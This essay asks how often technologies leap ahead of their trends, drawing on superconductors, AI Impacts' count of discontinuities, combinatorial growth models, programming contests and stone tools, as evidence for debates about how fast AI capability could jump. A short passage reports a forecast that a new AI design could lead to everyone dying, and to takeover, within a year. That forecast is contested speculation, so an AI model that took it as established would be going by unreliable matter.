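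The new state is much less durable than diamond. *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature* (Dumé, 2026) reports that it lasts at least three days at 77 K but degrades above 200 K, and that the samples are less than a tenth of a millimetre across. One sample seemed to reach 172 K, but Deng and colleagues could not repeat the result. At the pre-1987 rate of 0.41 K a year, the 18 K gain would have taken about 44 years. It took 33, so it came only about 11 years early.

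*Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports superconductivity at about 25°C under high pressure. The team saw the resistance fall to zero in two samples, and a magnetic field lowered the critical temperature, as it should in a superconductor. The samples were too small to test whether the material expels magnetic fields, the other classic sign of superconductivity. Physics World's *Ternary hydride shows signs of room-temperature superconductivity at high pressures* quotes an outside physicist, Sven Friedemann, who finds the evidence strong but is less sure of the exact crystal structure. Some caution is reasonable in this field because *Nature* published a claim of superconductivity at 288 K in 2020 and retracted it two years later.

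### Which ceiling was it?

The old limit was a good guide to the materials it was based on. Among superconductors that use the standard mechanism at ordinary pressure, the confirmed record is still 39 K, for magnesium diboride. The copper oxides exceed the limit because their electrons pair in some other way, which physicists still don't fully understand.

The hydrogen-rich materials are stronger evidence against the old belief, because they do use the standard mechanism. Sadovskii (2021), in *Limits of Eliashberg Theory and Bounds for Superconducting Transition Temperature*, concludes from them that the mechanism imposes no significant limit of the kind physicists had assumed. Hydrogen is the lightest element, so its atoms vibrate very fast. Raising ω from 200 K to 1,800 K in McMillan's formula raises the transition temperature from 29 K to 260 K. Theorists needed only to put in numbers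 for a different class of material to get the higher figure. Anyone who proposes a ceiling on intelligence or temperature should be able to say which class of systems it covers.

Physicists have since used fundamental constants to make several estimates of the maximum for the standard mechanism, which range from 300 to 600 K, even at ordinary pressure. Gao and colleagues think real materials will fall well short of that. They examined calculations for more than 20,000 metals and found that very fast vibrations nearly always had a weak effect on the electrons. Their best candidates, two compounds of lithium and hydrogen with silver or gold, should superconduct at roughly 110 to 115 K by their preferred method. They consider room-temperature superconductivity at ordinary pressure extremely unlikely with this mechanism.

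Their estimate deserves more trust than the limit of the 1970s because it draws on far more materials and applies to a stated mechanism and pressure. It could still be wrong about compounds outside the collection. The two candidates are unstable, and nobody had made either when Gao and colleagues published. They mentioned making such compounds under pressure and then releasing the pressure quickly, but called the idea unproved and highly speculative. A year later Deng and colleagues set their record with a similar method, though in a copper oxide, where electrons pair differently.

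## How often sudden leaps occur across many technologies

The atomic bomb and the first nonstop Atlantic flight are famous partly because they were abrupt, so they are poor evidence of how often technologies leap. Estimating that frequency, or base rate, requires looking across a whole class of comparable cases. Several researchers have tried, and their estimates depend heavily on which technologies they chose and what they measured.

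### The AI Impacts count

AI Impacts collected possible leaps from its researchers' ideas and online searches. In 2015 it also offered the public bounties for suggestions. For each candidate, the researchers looked for a measure of performance with a usable historical record. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, including building heights and deaths from syphilis.

| Type of discontinuity | Trends with at least one | Total found |
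|---|---|---|
| Any, 10 years or more | 20 | 88 |
| Large, 100 years or more | 15 | 39 |
| Robust, any size | 16 | 20 |
| Large and robust | 12 | 14 |

Some events moved several trends at once, so ten events account for the 14 large robust discontinuities. Grace finds the number of events more interesting, because anyone can define as many similar trends as they like.

| Date | Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
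|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First Atlantic telegraph cable | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second Atlantic telegraph cable | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | altitude | 227 |
| 1919 | First nonstop Atlantic flight | crossing speed | 351 |
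| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | length of span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Atomic bomb | energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | crossing speed of a weapon | about 500 |
| 1987 | YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | superconducting temperature | 140 |

Several of these leaps were large on only one measure. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The Paris Gun fired shells 42 kilometres into the air, but the shells were small and could hit nothing smaller than a city, and the barrel needed frequent replacement. The German army mainly wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. Such a gun may have been possible for some time before anybody thought it worth building.

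Leaps were most common in measures of a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. A builder can push one feature a long way by sacrificing the others. Six trends came closer to measuring how well a product serves its purpose, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day, and none had a large discontinuity.

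A technology's fame was a poor guide to whether it had caused a sudden leap. Penicillin produced no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used it widely. The total capacity of transatlantic telecommunications cables grew smoothly.

Large robust discontinuities accounted for an average of 14% of the total progress in a trend, or 38% in trends that had at least one. But the chance of such a leap in any given year was only about 0.1%. Pooling the years of all the trends gives an even lower rate, about 0.02%, because some records go back thousands of years with very little data.

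### Why the count is only a loose upper bound

Nearly a third of the 38 trends had a large robust discontinuity, but the share among ordinary technologies should be lower, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain leaps. If the 38 were the most abrupt of 380 trends, and none of the others contained such a leap, the true share would be about 3%. Nobody knows how many trends the researchers in effect passed over, so AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound.

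However, the researchers may have missed some leaps because they examined certain trends only over short periods. They also found many discontinuities where they hadn't expected any. Grace came to think that leaps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common.

The robustness test removed 25 of the 39 large discontinuities. The figures for book production, for example, come at intervals of 50 or 100 years, so a single high value can easily put the trend a century ahead. The test depends on Grace's judgement, and she expects that more work would correct many details. But she would be surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three.

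### The *Great Eastern* and the shape of the trend

The *Great Eastern* is the most doubtful of the ten. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but that route never had enough traffic. After years of losses, its owners sold it in 1864 to a company that used it to lay cables, including the second Atlantic telegraph.

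Measured against a hyperbola, the ship's lead shrinks from about 400 years to between 11 and 13. The size of the Royal Navy's largest warships had roughly followed such a curve, which was heading for infinity in the late 1860s. The lead was close to the longest possible, because a hyperbola passes through every finite size before it reaches infinity, so no ship can be further ahead of the curve than the time left until then. Using a hyperbola also removes all eleven discontinuities that AI Impacts had found in warship tonnage.

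The hyperbola described the past well but was a terrible forecast. Nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. In a separate study, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere dates the first longer ship to 1899 and credits Brunel with a lead of 41 years. Sempere measured the lead by when others caught up, which avoids assuming any curve but works only in hindsight. Forty years is probably the fairest of these estimates of how far the ship was ahead of its industry, and using it would remove the *Great Eastern* from the list of ten.

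Record times for travelling around the world raise the same problem. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was only one year ahead of a straight line through the earlier records, but 27.5 years ahead of the trend if each halving of the time counts as equal progress. The straight line is the worse choice here because it eventually predicts negative journey times.

Some of the leaps AI Impacts recorded may come from fitting a simple curve to a history that didn't follow one. In ten of the 38 trends, the researchers treated progress as linear in some periods and exponential in others, and all ten had discontinuities. Trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have any.

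### A sample of fifty technologies

Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about leaps. The technologies ranged from aviation and robotics to candle making and roller coasters. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its history contained a discontinuity. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He rated 12 of the discontinuities as big.

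That makes 24%, less than the 32% of AI Impacts' trends that had a large robust discontinuity. But it is high for a list that wasn't compiled to find leaps, and well above the roughly 5% that some people had assumed in arguments about AI.

Sempere used a looser standard, with no required number of years. He counted the Wright brothers as a big discontinuity because they were more analytical and capable than earlier pioneers, and radar because wartime funding drove it through several versions very quickly. Neither reason amounts to a jump in a measured trend. The first airplanes were slow, and the airspeed record rose fairly evenly for half a century afterward.

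Sempere was less strict because many old technologies have poor records. After the printing press arrived, the doubling time for book production in western Europe fell from 104 years to 43, and the price of books dropped sharply. AI Impacts did not count the price drop as robust, partly because prices had apparently fallen about as much when paper replaced parchment. Sempere thought a test that excluded the printing press was probably excluding real leaps.

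A researcher from the AI Impacts project replied that Sempere's quick reading was comparable only to the early stages of the project, when researchers looked for promising candidates. The two lists had eight technologies in common. Sempere thought seven of them plausibly had a big discontinuity, and the project's more detailed investigation had confirmed three. If the same proportion of his 12 candidates were confirmed, about five of the 50 technologies, or 10%, would have a large robust discontinuity.

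Sempere had reached roughly the same figure by assuming that a third of his 12 would survive. Among technologies that did leap, the average wait was 88 years, counted from 1750 or from the technology's start if that was later. This suggested a chance of about 1% a year for technologies that leap at all, and 0.1% a year for technologies in general. His result only weakly confirms AI Impacts' yearly rate, because he had taken the one-third assumption from AI Impacts' results.

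Sempere also suspected that broad fields inflated the count. Robotics, for example, contains many technologies, so it may well include a leap even if leaps are rare. He divided his list to check, and found big discontinuities in 24% of the broad fields and 24% of the narrow ones. A more serious weakness is that the ratings rely on his own judgement. He suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many of them, and suggested pooling the ratings of several people.

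Some critics think both counts should instead measure whether the people affected had time to react. Specialists may watch a technology improve year by year while everyone else is caught unprepared, as Japan's rulers were by Western ships. Sempere answered that some of his cases also count as sudden by this test. German submarines, for example, became much less effective once the Allies had radar.

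### Steps in performance and steady falls in cost

Two statistical studies of ordinary commercial technologies seem to contradict each other. Sood and colleagues found that performance stays flat and then jumps. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) found that costs fall exponentially, with random variation around the trend.

Sood and colleagues recorded the best product on sale each year in markets such as lighting, computer screens and car batteries. They held back the last five years of each record and tried to predict them with nine models. Using past performance alone, their step model had a typical error of 0.20 on a logarithmic scale, or about 22%, compared with 0.27 for the standard S-curve and 0.45 for the exponential. Assuming no change gave an error of 0.24, lower than that of any smooth curve. When the models also used information such as the number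 of competing technologies, the step model's error fell to 0.13, compared with 0.30 for the next best of these models, though in percentage terms it only tied with three of the smooth curves.

Most of these steps were much smaller than the jump made by the atomic bomb. By the model's estimates, incandescent bulbs became about 12% more efficient once every 20 years, while magnetic storage improved by about 42% every 15 months. Regular steps like these only bring a technology back to its average trend, so they don't count as discontinuities on AI Impacts' scale.

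Because technologies often improve in steps, it is risky to declare an old one finished. Liquid-crystal screens overtook cathode-ray tubes, the bulky older kind, in resolution in 1996, but the tubes regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001. Anyone who fitted an S-curve to the tubes during a flat period could easily have mistaken the pause for a permanent limit.

Farmer and Lafond collected the unit costs of 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Their basic model is

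log(cost this year) = log(cost last year) + μ + n

where μ is the technology's usual yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and n is a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a lucky year leaves costs lower than they would otherwise have been in every later year. Farmer and Lafond got a better fit by letting part of each shock carry over into the following year.

They tested the method by going back to past dates and forecasting up to 20 years ahead from only six years of data. This gave them 6,391 forecasts. In the basic model, the squared error grows in proportion to

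h + h² ÷ m

where h is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes behind the forecast. The first term comes from new shocks, and the second from misjudging the trend. With m equal to 5, the total rises from 1.2 for a one-year forecast to 100 for a 20-year forecast, so the typical error becomes about nine times as large. The real errors grew in much this way. Farmer and Lafond also found little evidence that extreme errors were more common than their model allowed.

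The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. The best product on sale improves only when somebody launches a better one. Average costs can fall with every small saving in a factory, and yearly averages smooth out some of the steps that remain. Sood and colleagues left cost out of their data and assumed that nothing improved between steps.

Costs also fell unevenly. The cost of memory chips changed by an average of −0.45 a year on the logarithmic scale, with a typical shock of 0.38. In an ordinary year, it could therefore fall by anywhere from 7% to 56%.

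When a technology improves slowly, random variation alone can produce a moderate discontinuity. The cost of aluminium fell by about 2% a year, with typical shocks of 8%. A favourable shock of about 20%, or two and a half times the typical size, would put aluminium ten years ahead of its trend in a single year. If the shocks follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, one that large should occur about once in 160 years. A hundred-year leap would need a shock 25 times the typical size, which chance would practically never produce, so a leap that large needs another explanation.

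Farmer and Lafond's 53 records can't rule out such leaps, because most are short and together they cover only about 1,000 years. At AI Impacts' rate of 0.1% a year, they should contain about one large robust discontinuity, so finding none would prove little. The records also can't show how often progress stalls, because Farmer and Lafond dropped the 13 technologies without a clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose.

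### What happens before and after a major advance

Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the AI Impacts investigation, looked at what surrounds a major advance. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, describes four patterns:

1. The first version of a new technology is almost always of little practical value.
2. Progress often speeds up after a major advance.
3. Lesser-known but substantial advances usually come before the famous one, often after a long period of stagnation.
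4. Experts still disagree about what will work until somebody succeeds.

The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first telegraph cable failed within weeks. Korzekwa treats the atomic bomb as the clearest exception.

Telecommunications show the second pattern. Their performance, measured as the amount of data multiplied by the distance it travels, doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years afterwards. In the larger collection, Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Computer hardware is an exception, because it kept improving at a similar pace through several changes of technology.

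Faster progress after a leap doesn't always last. Within about a century of building the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser, the Egyptians had built one that was 146.5 metres tall. Nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, almost four thousand years later.

Korzekwa often found that an advance which looked sudden had followed several years of rapid progress. This third pattern matters most to anyone hoping for a warning. Artificial light, for example, hardly became more intense for centuries, and improved only slowly from about 1800 to the 1930s. Powerful electric lamps came next, followed in the early 1940s by explosive flashes of argon gas. These advances made the first laser, in 1960, a smaller leap than it would otherwise have been.

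He also gives a more mundane explanation. Most of his examples date from two or three centuries in which technology in general was accelerating, so almost any major advance would have followed unusually fast progress. Fast progress can also give only a short warning of a leap. The record temperature for superconductors had not risen for 12 years before the discovery of 1986, and the large leap came only about a year later.

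Experts often disagreed about basic matters. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work, and members of the Manhattan Project gave widely different estimates of the bomb's power. But they mostly agreed on the outline of the problem and knew which questions were still open. Disagreement about whether a method will work is therefore weak evidence that success is far away.

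Korzekwa estimates a roughly 50% chance that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong. If the four were equally doubtful and independent, each would have about a 16% chance of being mostly wrong. He did not test the patterns statistically. Most of his cases began as candidates for the AI Impacts investigation, so, like the 38 trends, they are not a random sample.

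## How small improvements combine: models and experiments

Historical counts show roughly how often technologies leap, but not why one series of small improvements produces steady progress and another produces a sudden jump. Small gains usually add up smoothly when there are many of them and each is useful by itself. A leap is more likely when the gains have little effect until the last one is in place, or when each gain makes the next ones come faster.

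### The arithmetic of combination

Suppose engineers make ten improvements to a machine. If each adds a tenth of the machine's original output, together they double it. If each raises the current output by 10%, the gains multiply, and the final output is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the original. Each of these multiplying gains is larger than the last in absolute terms, but it is still 10%, and no single improvement stands out.

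When a machine needs all its parts to work, small improvements in their reliability multiply. If a machine has ten parts and each works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole machine works 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. If each part works 98% of the time, the machine works 82% of the time. Making the parts less than a quarter more reliable makes the machine more than seven times as reliable, which could turn a useless prototype into a product.

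Engineers who upgraded one part at a time would still see the change coming. The machine's reliability would rise from 11% to 13%, then 16%, 20%, 24%, 30%, 36%, 44%, 54%, 67% and 82%. Only a customer who ignored the machine until it worked most of the time would be surprised. But the change becomes more abrupt as the number of parts grows. With 100 parts, improving the reliability of each from 95% to 99% raises the machine's reliability from 0.6% to 37%.

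A bottleneck can also hold back the benefit of other improvements until it is removed. If a job has one stage that takes 90 hours and another that takes 10, making the long stage a hundred times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 10.9. Further work on that stage can save at most another 0.9 hours. Making the short stage ten times faster then cuts the total to 1.9 hours, so the job runs almost six times as fast. The same improvement made at the start would only have cut the total from 100 hours to 91. Slow loading limited the usefulness of the rifle's accuracy in much the same way until the expanding bullet made loading faster.

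### When one part improves slowly

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, modelled a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. At every step, the model picks a component at random and draws new costs for it and for the components that depend on it. It keeps the changes only if they lower the combined cost of that group. After many attempts, the total cost follows

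cost ∝ attempts^(−1/(γd))

where d is the number of components that each change affects and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of one component. If γd is 3, every doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 20%. Many real industries show a similar fall with each doubling of their cumulative production. A larger d slows progress, because a change that helps one component often makes another worse.

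The model also produces plateaus and sudden drops in cost. If several components are equally hard to improve, their lucky and unlucky periods average out and the total cost falls steadily. If one component is much harder to improve than the rest, it eventually accounts for most of the cost. The total then barely changes until a rare improvement to that component cuts it sharply. Uneven progress therefore doesn't require a change of method. The model can't represent such a change, because its design is fixed.

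### Overlapping S-curves

A chain of S-curves can look steady or uneven, depending on when each new method arrives. Suppose one arrives every ten years, with a ceiling ten times as high as the last one's. If each new method catches up with the old one just as the old one flattens, the best available performance rises about tenfold per decade. If the new method comes late, performance plateaus until it arrives. Performance leaps if something keeps the new method out of use after it has become better, as limited range did with aircraft over the Atlantic, and the leap comes once it is in use.

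Computers are the standard example. Their builders moved from electromechanical relays to vacuum tubes, then to separate transistors, and then to chips with many transistors on one piece of silicon. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. This trend, now called Moore's law, has lasted through many changes in materials and manufacturing.

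Several factors multiply to give a processor's speed:

calculations per second = clock ticks per second × calculations per tick in each core × number of cores

Clock speeds in personal computers rose from about 100 million ticks a second in the mid-1990s to 3.8 billion in 2004, and then almost stopped rising. A chip's power use grows with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage. For decades, engineers had lowered the voltage as they shrank the transistors, which let them raise clock speeds without overheating the chip. By the mid-2000s, lowering the voltage further made the transistors leak too much current, so faster chips would have overheated. Twenty years later, the fastest personal computers reached only about 6 billion ticks a second, in short bursts.

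Total performance kept rising because manufacturers used the extra transistors for more cores. The world's fastest supercomputer made about 71 trillion calculations a second in November 2004 and 1.7 quintillion in November 2024, roughly 25,000 times as many. This overstates the improvement in the chips, since the later machine was also much larger and more expensive. More cores were not as useful as faster clocks, because programmers had to split their work into pieces that could run at the same time, and tasks that were hard to split gained far less.

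Whole economies average out uneven progress in a similar way. Field (1994), in *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855*, argues that technology contributes fairly steadily to overall growth even though progress in individual industries is often highly discontinuous. A smooth total is therefore weak evidence that its parts improved smoothly, though it is better evidence that no one part was large enough, or jumped far enough, to dominate the rest.

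### Circuits made from simpler circuits

In the models so far, each part only gets better at what it already does. In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004), the economist Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak tested whether random combination could also produce new abilities. Their program started with a single component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1, and a list of useful tasks, from flipping a single binary digit to adding two eight-digit binary numbers. At each step, it wired together up to a dozen existing circuits at random. If the result did a listed task better than any existing circuit, or with fewer components, the program kept it as a component for later inventions.

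The program built circuits as complicated as a four-digit adder within 250,000 steps. When given a shorter list of tasks related to addition, it built an eight-digit adder within 64,000 steps. That adder is one of more than 10^177,554 possible functions with the same number of inputs and outputs, so random wiring would practically never have found it from scratch.

The program succeeded because simpler circuits were useful in themselves. One of the listed tasks was the full adder, which adds the two digits in a column of a sum and the digit carried from the previous column. When Arthur and Polak removed it from the list, the program failed to find even a two-digit adder in a million steps. Siege warfare similarly gave guns a use while they were still being improved.

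Inventions came slowly at first and then in clusters. Once the program had a circuit for OR, which outputs 1 if either input is 1, it soon found versions with three, four and five inputs. New abilities can therefore arrive in bursts even when every step is a modest recombination. These bursts are in the number of completed tasks, so they are not discontinuities on AI Impacts' scale, which applies to jumps in one measure of performance.

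The simulation made invention easier by also keeping circuits that did a task partly right. It also depended on tasks with a regular structure. When Arthur and Polak set tasks with no pattern, the program often failed, because simple circuits were no longer useful pieces of complicated ones. Unlike the program, real engineers don't wire parts together at random or work from a fixed list.

### A long flat period and then an explosion

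If new things come from combining old ones, each invention also increases the number of possible inventions. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, used this idea to explain the industrial revolution. If M is the number of different goods in the economy, their equation is

M(t+1) − M(t) = P × [α₁C(M,1) + α₂C(M,2) + α₃C(M,3) + α₄C(M,4)]

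Here C(M,i) is the number of ways to choose i goods from M. P multiplied by αᵢ is the chance that a given set of i goods yields a valuable new one, and this chance is smaller for larger sets. The first term covers changes to a single good, such as a better axe. The second covers pairs, such as the glider and the petrol engine that together made the airplane.

The number of sets grows much faster than the number of goods. Fifty goods make 1,225 pairs and 230,300 sets of four, while 100 goods make 4,950 pairs and about 3.9 million sets of four. With the weights that Koppl and colleagues chose, sets of four already supply about 85% of new goods when M is 50. Growth is then roughly proportional to M⁴, which gives

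M(t) ≈ M(0) ÷ (1 − t/T)^(1/3)

where T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. If T is 2,000 years after the start, the number of goods grows like this:

| Year | Goods, compared with year 0 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1.3 times |
| 1800 | 2.2 times |
| 1980 | 4.6 times |
| 1998 | 10 times |

The same rule applies throughout, and nobody makes a special discovery in 1800 or 1980. Growth looks flat for most of the period because there are few goods to combine, then explodes because every new good raises the rate at which others appear. Koppl and colleagues conclude that the industrial revolution needs no special cause, such as English institutions or Protestant religion, and that its start in England was largely an accident.

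Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, studied versions of the equation that allow combinations of any size. If they start with two objects and every combination succeeds, the count goes 2, 3, 7, 127 and then about 10³⁸. If only one combination in 10,000 succeeds, the count still explodes, but only after about 7,800 steps. Losing old objects to obsolescence usually makes little difference. Above a critical rate of loss the whole collection dies out, but below it the explosion is only delayed. In one example, a loss rate within 0.02% of the critical value delayed the explosion from step 85 to step 686.

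In one variant of their model, Cortês and colleagues made changes to single objects common and combinations very rare. The number of objects grew by a steady 1% per step for about 200 steps, until combinations came to dominate and the count exploded. The earlier data followed an exponential curve so closely that they gave essentially no warning. A smooth trend therefore can't rule out a later explosion, although someone who knew the equation could have predicted this one.

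These explosions depend on the generous assumptions that the chance of success never falls as the easy ideas run out and that people try every combination, however many there are. Koppl and colleagues also multiply economic output by the number of goods, so doubling the number of goods doubles output even if labour and capital stay the same. Their fit to the history of world output is weaker evidence than it looks, because they used historical population figures as an input, and these also stay low for centuries and then rise sharply. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019), which analyses a random version of the model, acknowledges that rapid population growth is a simple alternative explanation for the shape of the curve.

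Koppl and colleagues are careful about predicting the future. They recall a 1960 paper that extrapolated world population to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, but the year was apparently meant seriously. The population growth rate began to fall around 1970.

### More combinations, slower gains

Most combinations are useless. The economist Charles Jones repeats a colleague's remark that many would be like chicken ice cream. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), Jones assumes that people use only the best recipe they have found, so progress depends on how quickly the best one improves. If each of N ingredients can be included or left out, there are 2^N possible recipes, and Jones gives each a random quality. When very good recipes are rare enough, as with a bell curve or an exponential distribution, the search for better ones has sharply diminishing returns.

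With the exponential distribution, the quality of the best recipe grows only with the logarithm of the number of recipes:

best ∝ log(2^N) = N × log 2

Going from 10 ingredients to 20 raises the number of recipes from about a thousand to about a million, but the best recipe becomes only about twice as good. If researchers add ingredients at a steady percentage rate, the best recipe improves at the same rate. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) reaches a similar result by simulation. In the simulation, inventors who combine existing ideas make slow, hesitant progress at first and then improve performance exponentially.

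The result changes if outstanding recipes are more common. Suppose the chance of finding a recipe better than x falls only as x⁻⁵. Then every ten extra ingredients make the best recipe about four times as good, and steady percentage growth in ingredients would produce explosive growth. The outcome therefore depends on how much better the rare best combinations are and how many combinations people can test. Jones's evidence for the milder case is that patents and academic papers have multiplied, as they should if growth depends on a growing number of modest ideas. This is suggestive, but patent counts also depend on laws and on how eagerly companies file.

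### Tweaks and leaps in programming contests

Small and large improvements are easier to compare when someone has recorded every attempt. From 1998 to 2012 the software company MathWorks ran week-long contests in which anyone could copy and alter the other entrants' programs. A computer could not solve the problems exactly in the time available, so there was always room to improve. In *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) analysed 47,967 entries from 19 of these contests. On average, the best final program scored 40 times better than the first entry.

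Miu and colleagues compared each entry's code with that of the current leader. They called an entry a tweak if it mostly copied the leader's code, and a leap if it shared little of it. People submitted two or three tweaks for every leap, but among the 6% or so of entries that took the lead, there were 16 tweaks for every leap. A tweak was therefore five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead.

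Successful leaps gained much more than successful tweaks, averaging 0.0033 against 0.0003 on a scale that makes the contests comparable. Sixteen tweaks together gained about 0.0048, compared with 0.0033 for one leap, so tweaks supplied roughly 60% of the progress and leaps roughly 40%. The split is approximate because the average for tweaks has only one significant digit and individual gains varied enormously. Miu and colleagues also measured gains in points rather than percentages, which gives less weight to improvements late in a contest, when scores were already good.

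Even the leaps were partly recombinations. Successful leaps contained lines from an average of 36 earlier entries, compared with 64 for successful tweaks. As entrants copied the leader, their programs became more alike, and Miu and colleagues warn that a crowd can settle on a mediocre approach because it has already put so much work into it. In a later analysis of the same contests, *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (2020), Miu, Gulley and colleagues found that progress came mainly from people who copied at some times and innovated at others.

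The contests are a good model of competition within a fixed task. Nobody could win by inventing a program that did something else, so the contests are little help in understanding changes like the one from sailing ships to aircraft. Scores stayed flat and then jumped, even though about a hundred people were working on the same problem. This is some evidence against the idea that a field with many competitors always improves smoothly, although a week-long contest gives competitors little time to find intermediate improvements.

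### Old technology in a new use

Some apparent leaps involve hardly any new technology. Levinthal (1998), in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, borrows the idea of speciation from biology, where a population that moves into a new habitat can become a new species. He argues that the critical event in a technological revolution is usually applying existing technology to a new use. The new users want different things from the technology and may have far more money to spend, so it develops quickly in a new direction.

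Adner and Levinthal's *The Emergence of Emerging Technologies* gives wireless communication and the internet as examples of seeming revolutions that did not come from an isolated technical breakthrough. Radio began as laboratory equipment for testing a theory of electromagnetism. Ships then used it to send telegraph messages, and companies later broadcast music and news to homes. The equipment had been improving for decades before broadcasting began, though broadcasting seemed sudden to the public.

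The Atlantic flight of 1919 fits this account well, since Alcock and Brown flew a bomber with extra fuel tanks. The atomic bomb doesn't fit it, because its energy came from a process that no earlier weapon had used. Levinthal's argument works best for leaps in sales or social importance, and for leaps in performance where an existing technology was better at a new job before anyone used it for that job.

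### Whether small changes can lead to a new design

In March 2025 the writer Thane Ruthenis published *A Bear Case*, which forecast that language models would not lead to human-level general AI. He expected somebody to find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and thought it might be only a slight tweak to existing models. He wrote that, by default, everyone would die within a year of that discovery. The discussion of his post also covered how new designs arise in general.

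Ruthenis argued that small changes can turn one design into another only if a path of useful intermediate designs connects them. Evolution has such a path because it can alter a genome a little at a time. Neural network training has one too, because it slightly adjusts millions of internal numbers. In his view, human inventors have no equivalent. They didn't reach the airplane by altering carriages, the atomic bomb by tinkering with TNT, or transformers by taking small steps from the simplest neural networks.

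Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, replied that steady progress needs only many separate sources of improvement, each fairly small, and not a continuous path between designs. He pointed to a public competition to train a small language model quickly, in which 21 innovations made training 15 times faster. If they contributed equally, each made it about 14% faster, since 1.14²¹ is roughly 15. The innovations affected almost every part of the system, so no one part had to keep improving forever.

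Kwa also denied that the transformer was a single step. Researchers had first developed several of its ingredients separately, and another participant noted that some were already using attention, its central mechanism, in machine translation three years earlier. Kwa saw no clear jump in language models' accuracy when transformers arrived, only a possible change of less than twofold in the rate of progress. A discovery that led to takeover within a year, after eight years of little progress, would need roughly an eightfold change in that rate.

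Ruthenis answered that cars did not come from breeding better horses. Kwa agreed that technologies from another line of invention often displace established ones, but thought that well-funded technologies still tend to improve without large jumps and that early cars were only a little better than horses. Ruthenis then said his argument had always been about designs, and he declined to use past technologies as evidence of whether a new AI design would cause a leap in ability.

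Ruthenis and Kwa were largely answering different questions. Ruthenis was right that small changes to an old design can't always lead to a new one, and Kwa was right that such a new design need not bring a jump in performance. Ruthenis's own guess at the reason was that a new approach usually reaches the market as soon as it is slightly better than the old one, which is close to Christiano's point about early cars.

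## Human evolution and the long stasis of stone tools

Human evolution is the only case in which general intelligence increased. Our ancestors' brains grew almost fourfold over about three million years. Their stone tools changed very slowly for most of that time, then began to change faster. Yudkowsky thinks this history suggests that a modest change in the design of a mind can greatly increase its power. Christiano thinks evolution is a poor guide to AI, because it was not selecting for engineering ability.

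### A million years of hand-axes

The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. Their makers were hominins, the branch of the apes that includes humans and their extinct relatives. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, dates the next two traditions. From about 2.9 million years ago, Oldowan toolmakers struck sharp flakes off stone cores. From about 1.75 million years ago, Acheulean toolmakers also shaped stones on both faces to make hand-axes. Hominins kept making hand-axes for nearly 60,000 generations, until roughly 300,000 years ago.

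Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured progress by counting the steps needed to make each kind of tool. For comparison, they also counted the steps in tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, by inexperienced people and by random flaking. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the results:

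| Period (years ago) | Steps per tool | Compared with the simple tools |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million | 1–6 | within their range |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 4–7 | overlapping, slightly above |
| after 600,000 | 5–18 | far above at the top end |

The maximum rose by one step between the first two periods and by eleven between the second and third. At the earlier pace, eleven steps would have taken about 15 million years. The second rise is an enormous discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale, but the result is not robust because it is based on three broad periods and an almost flat earlier trend. The minimum hardly moved, so toolmakers kept using simple methods alongside the complicated ones.

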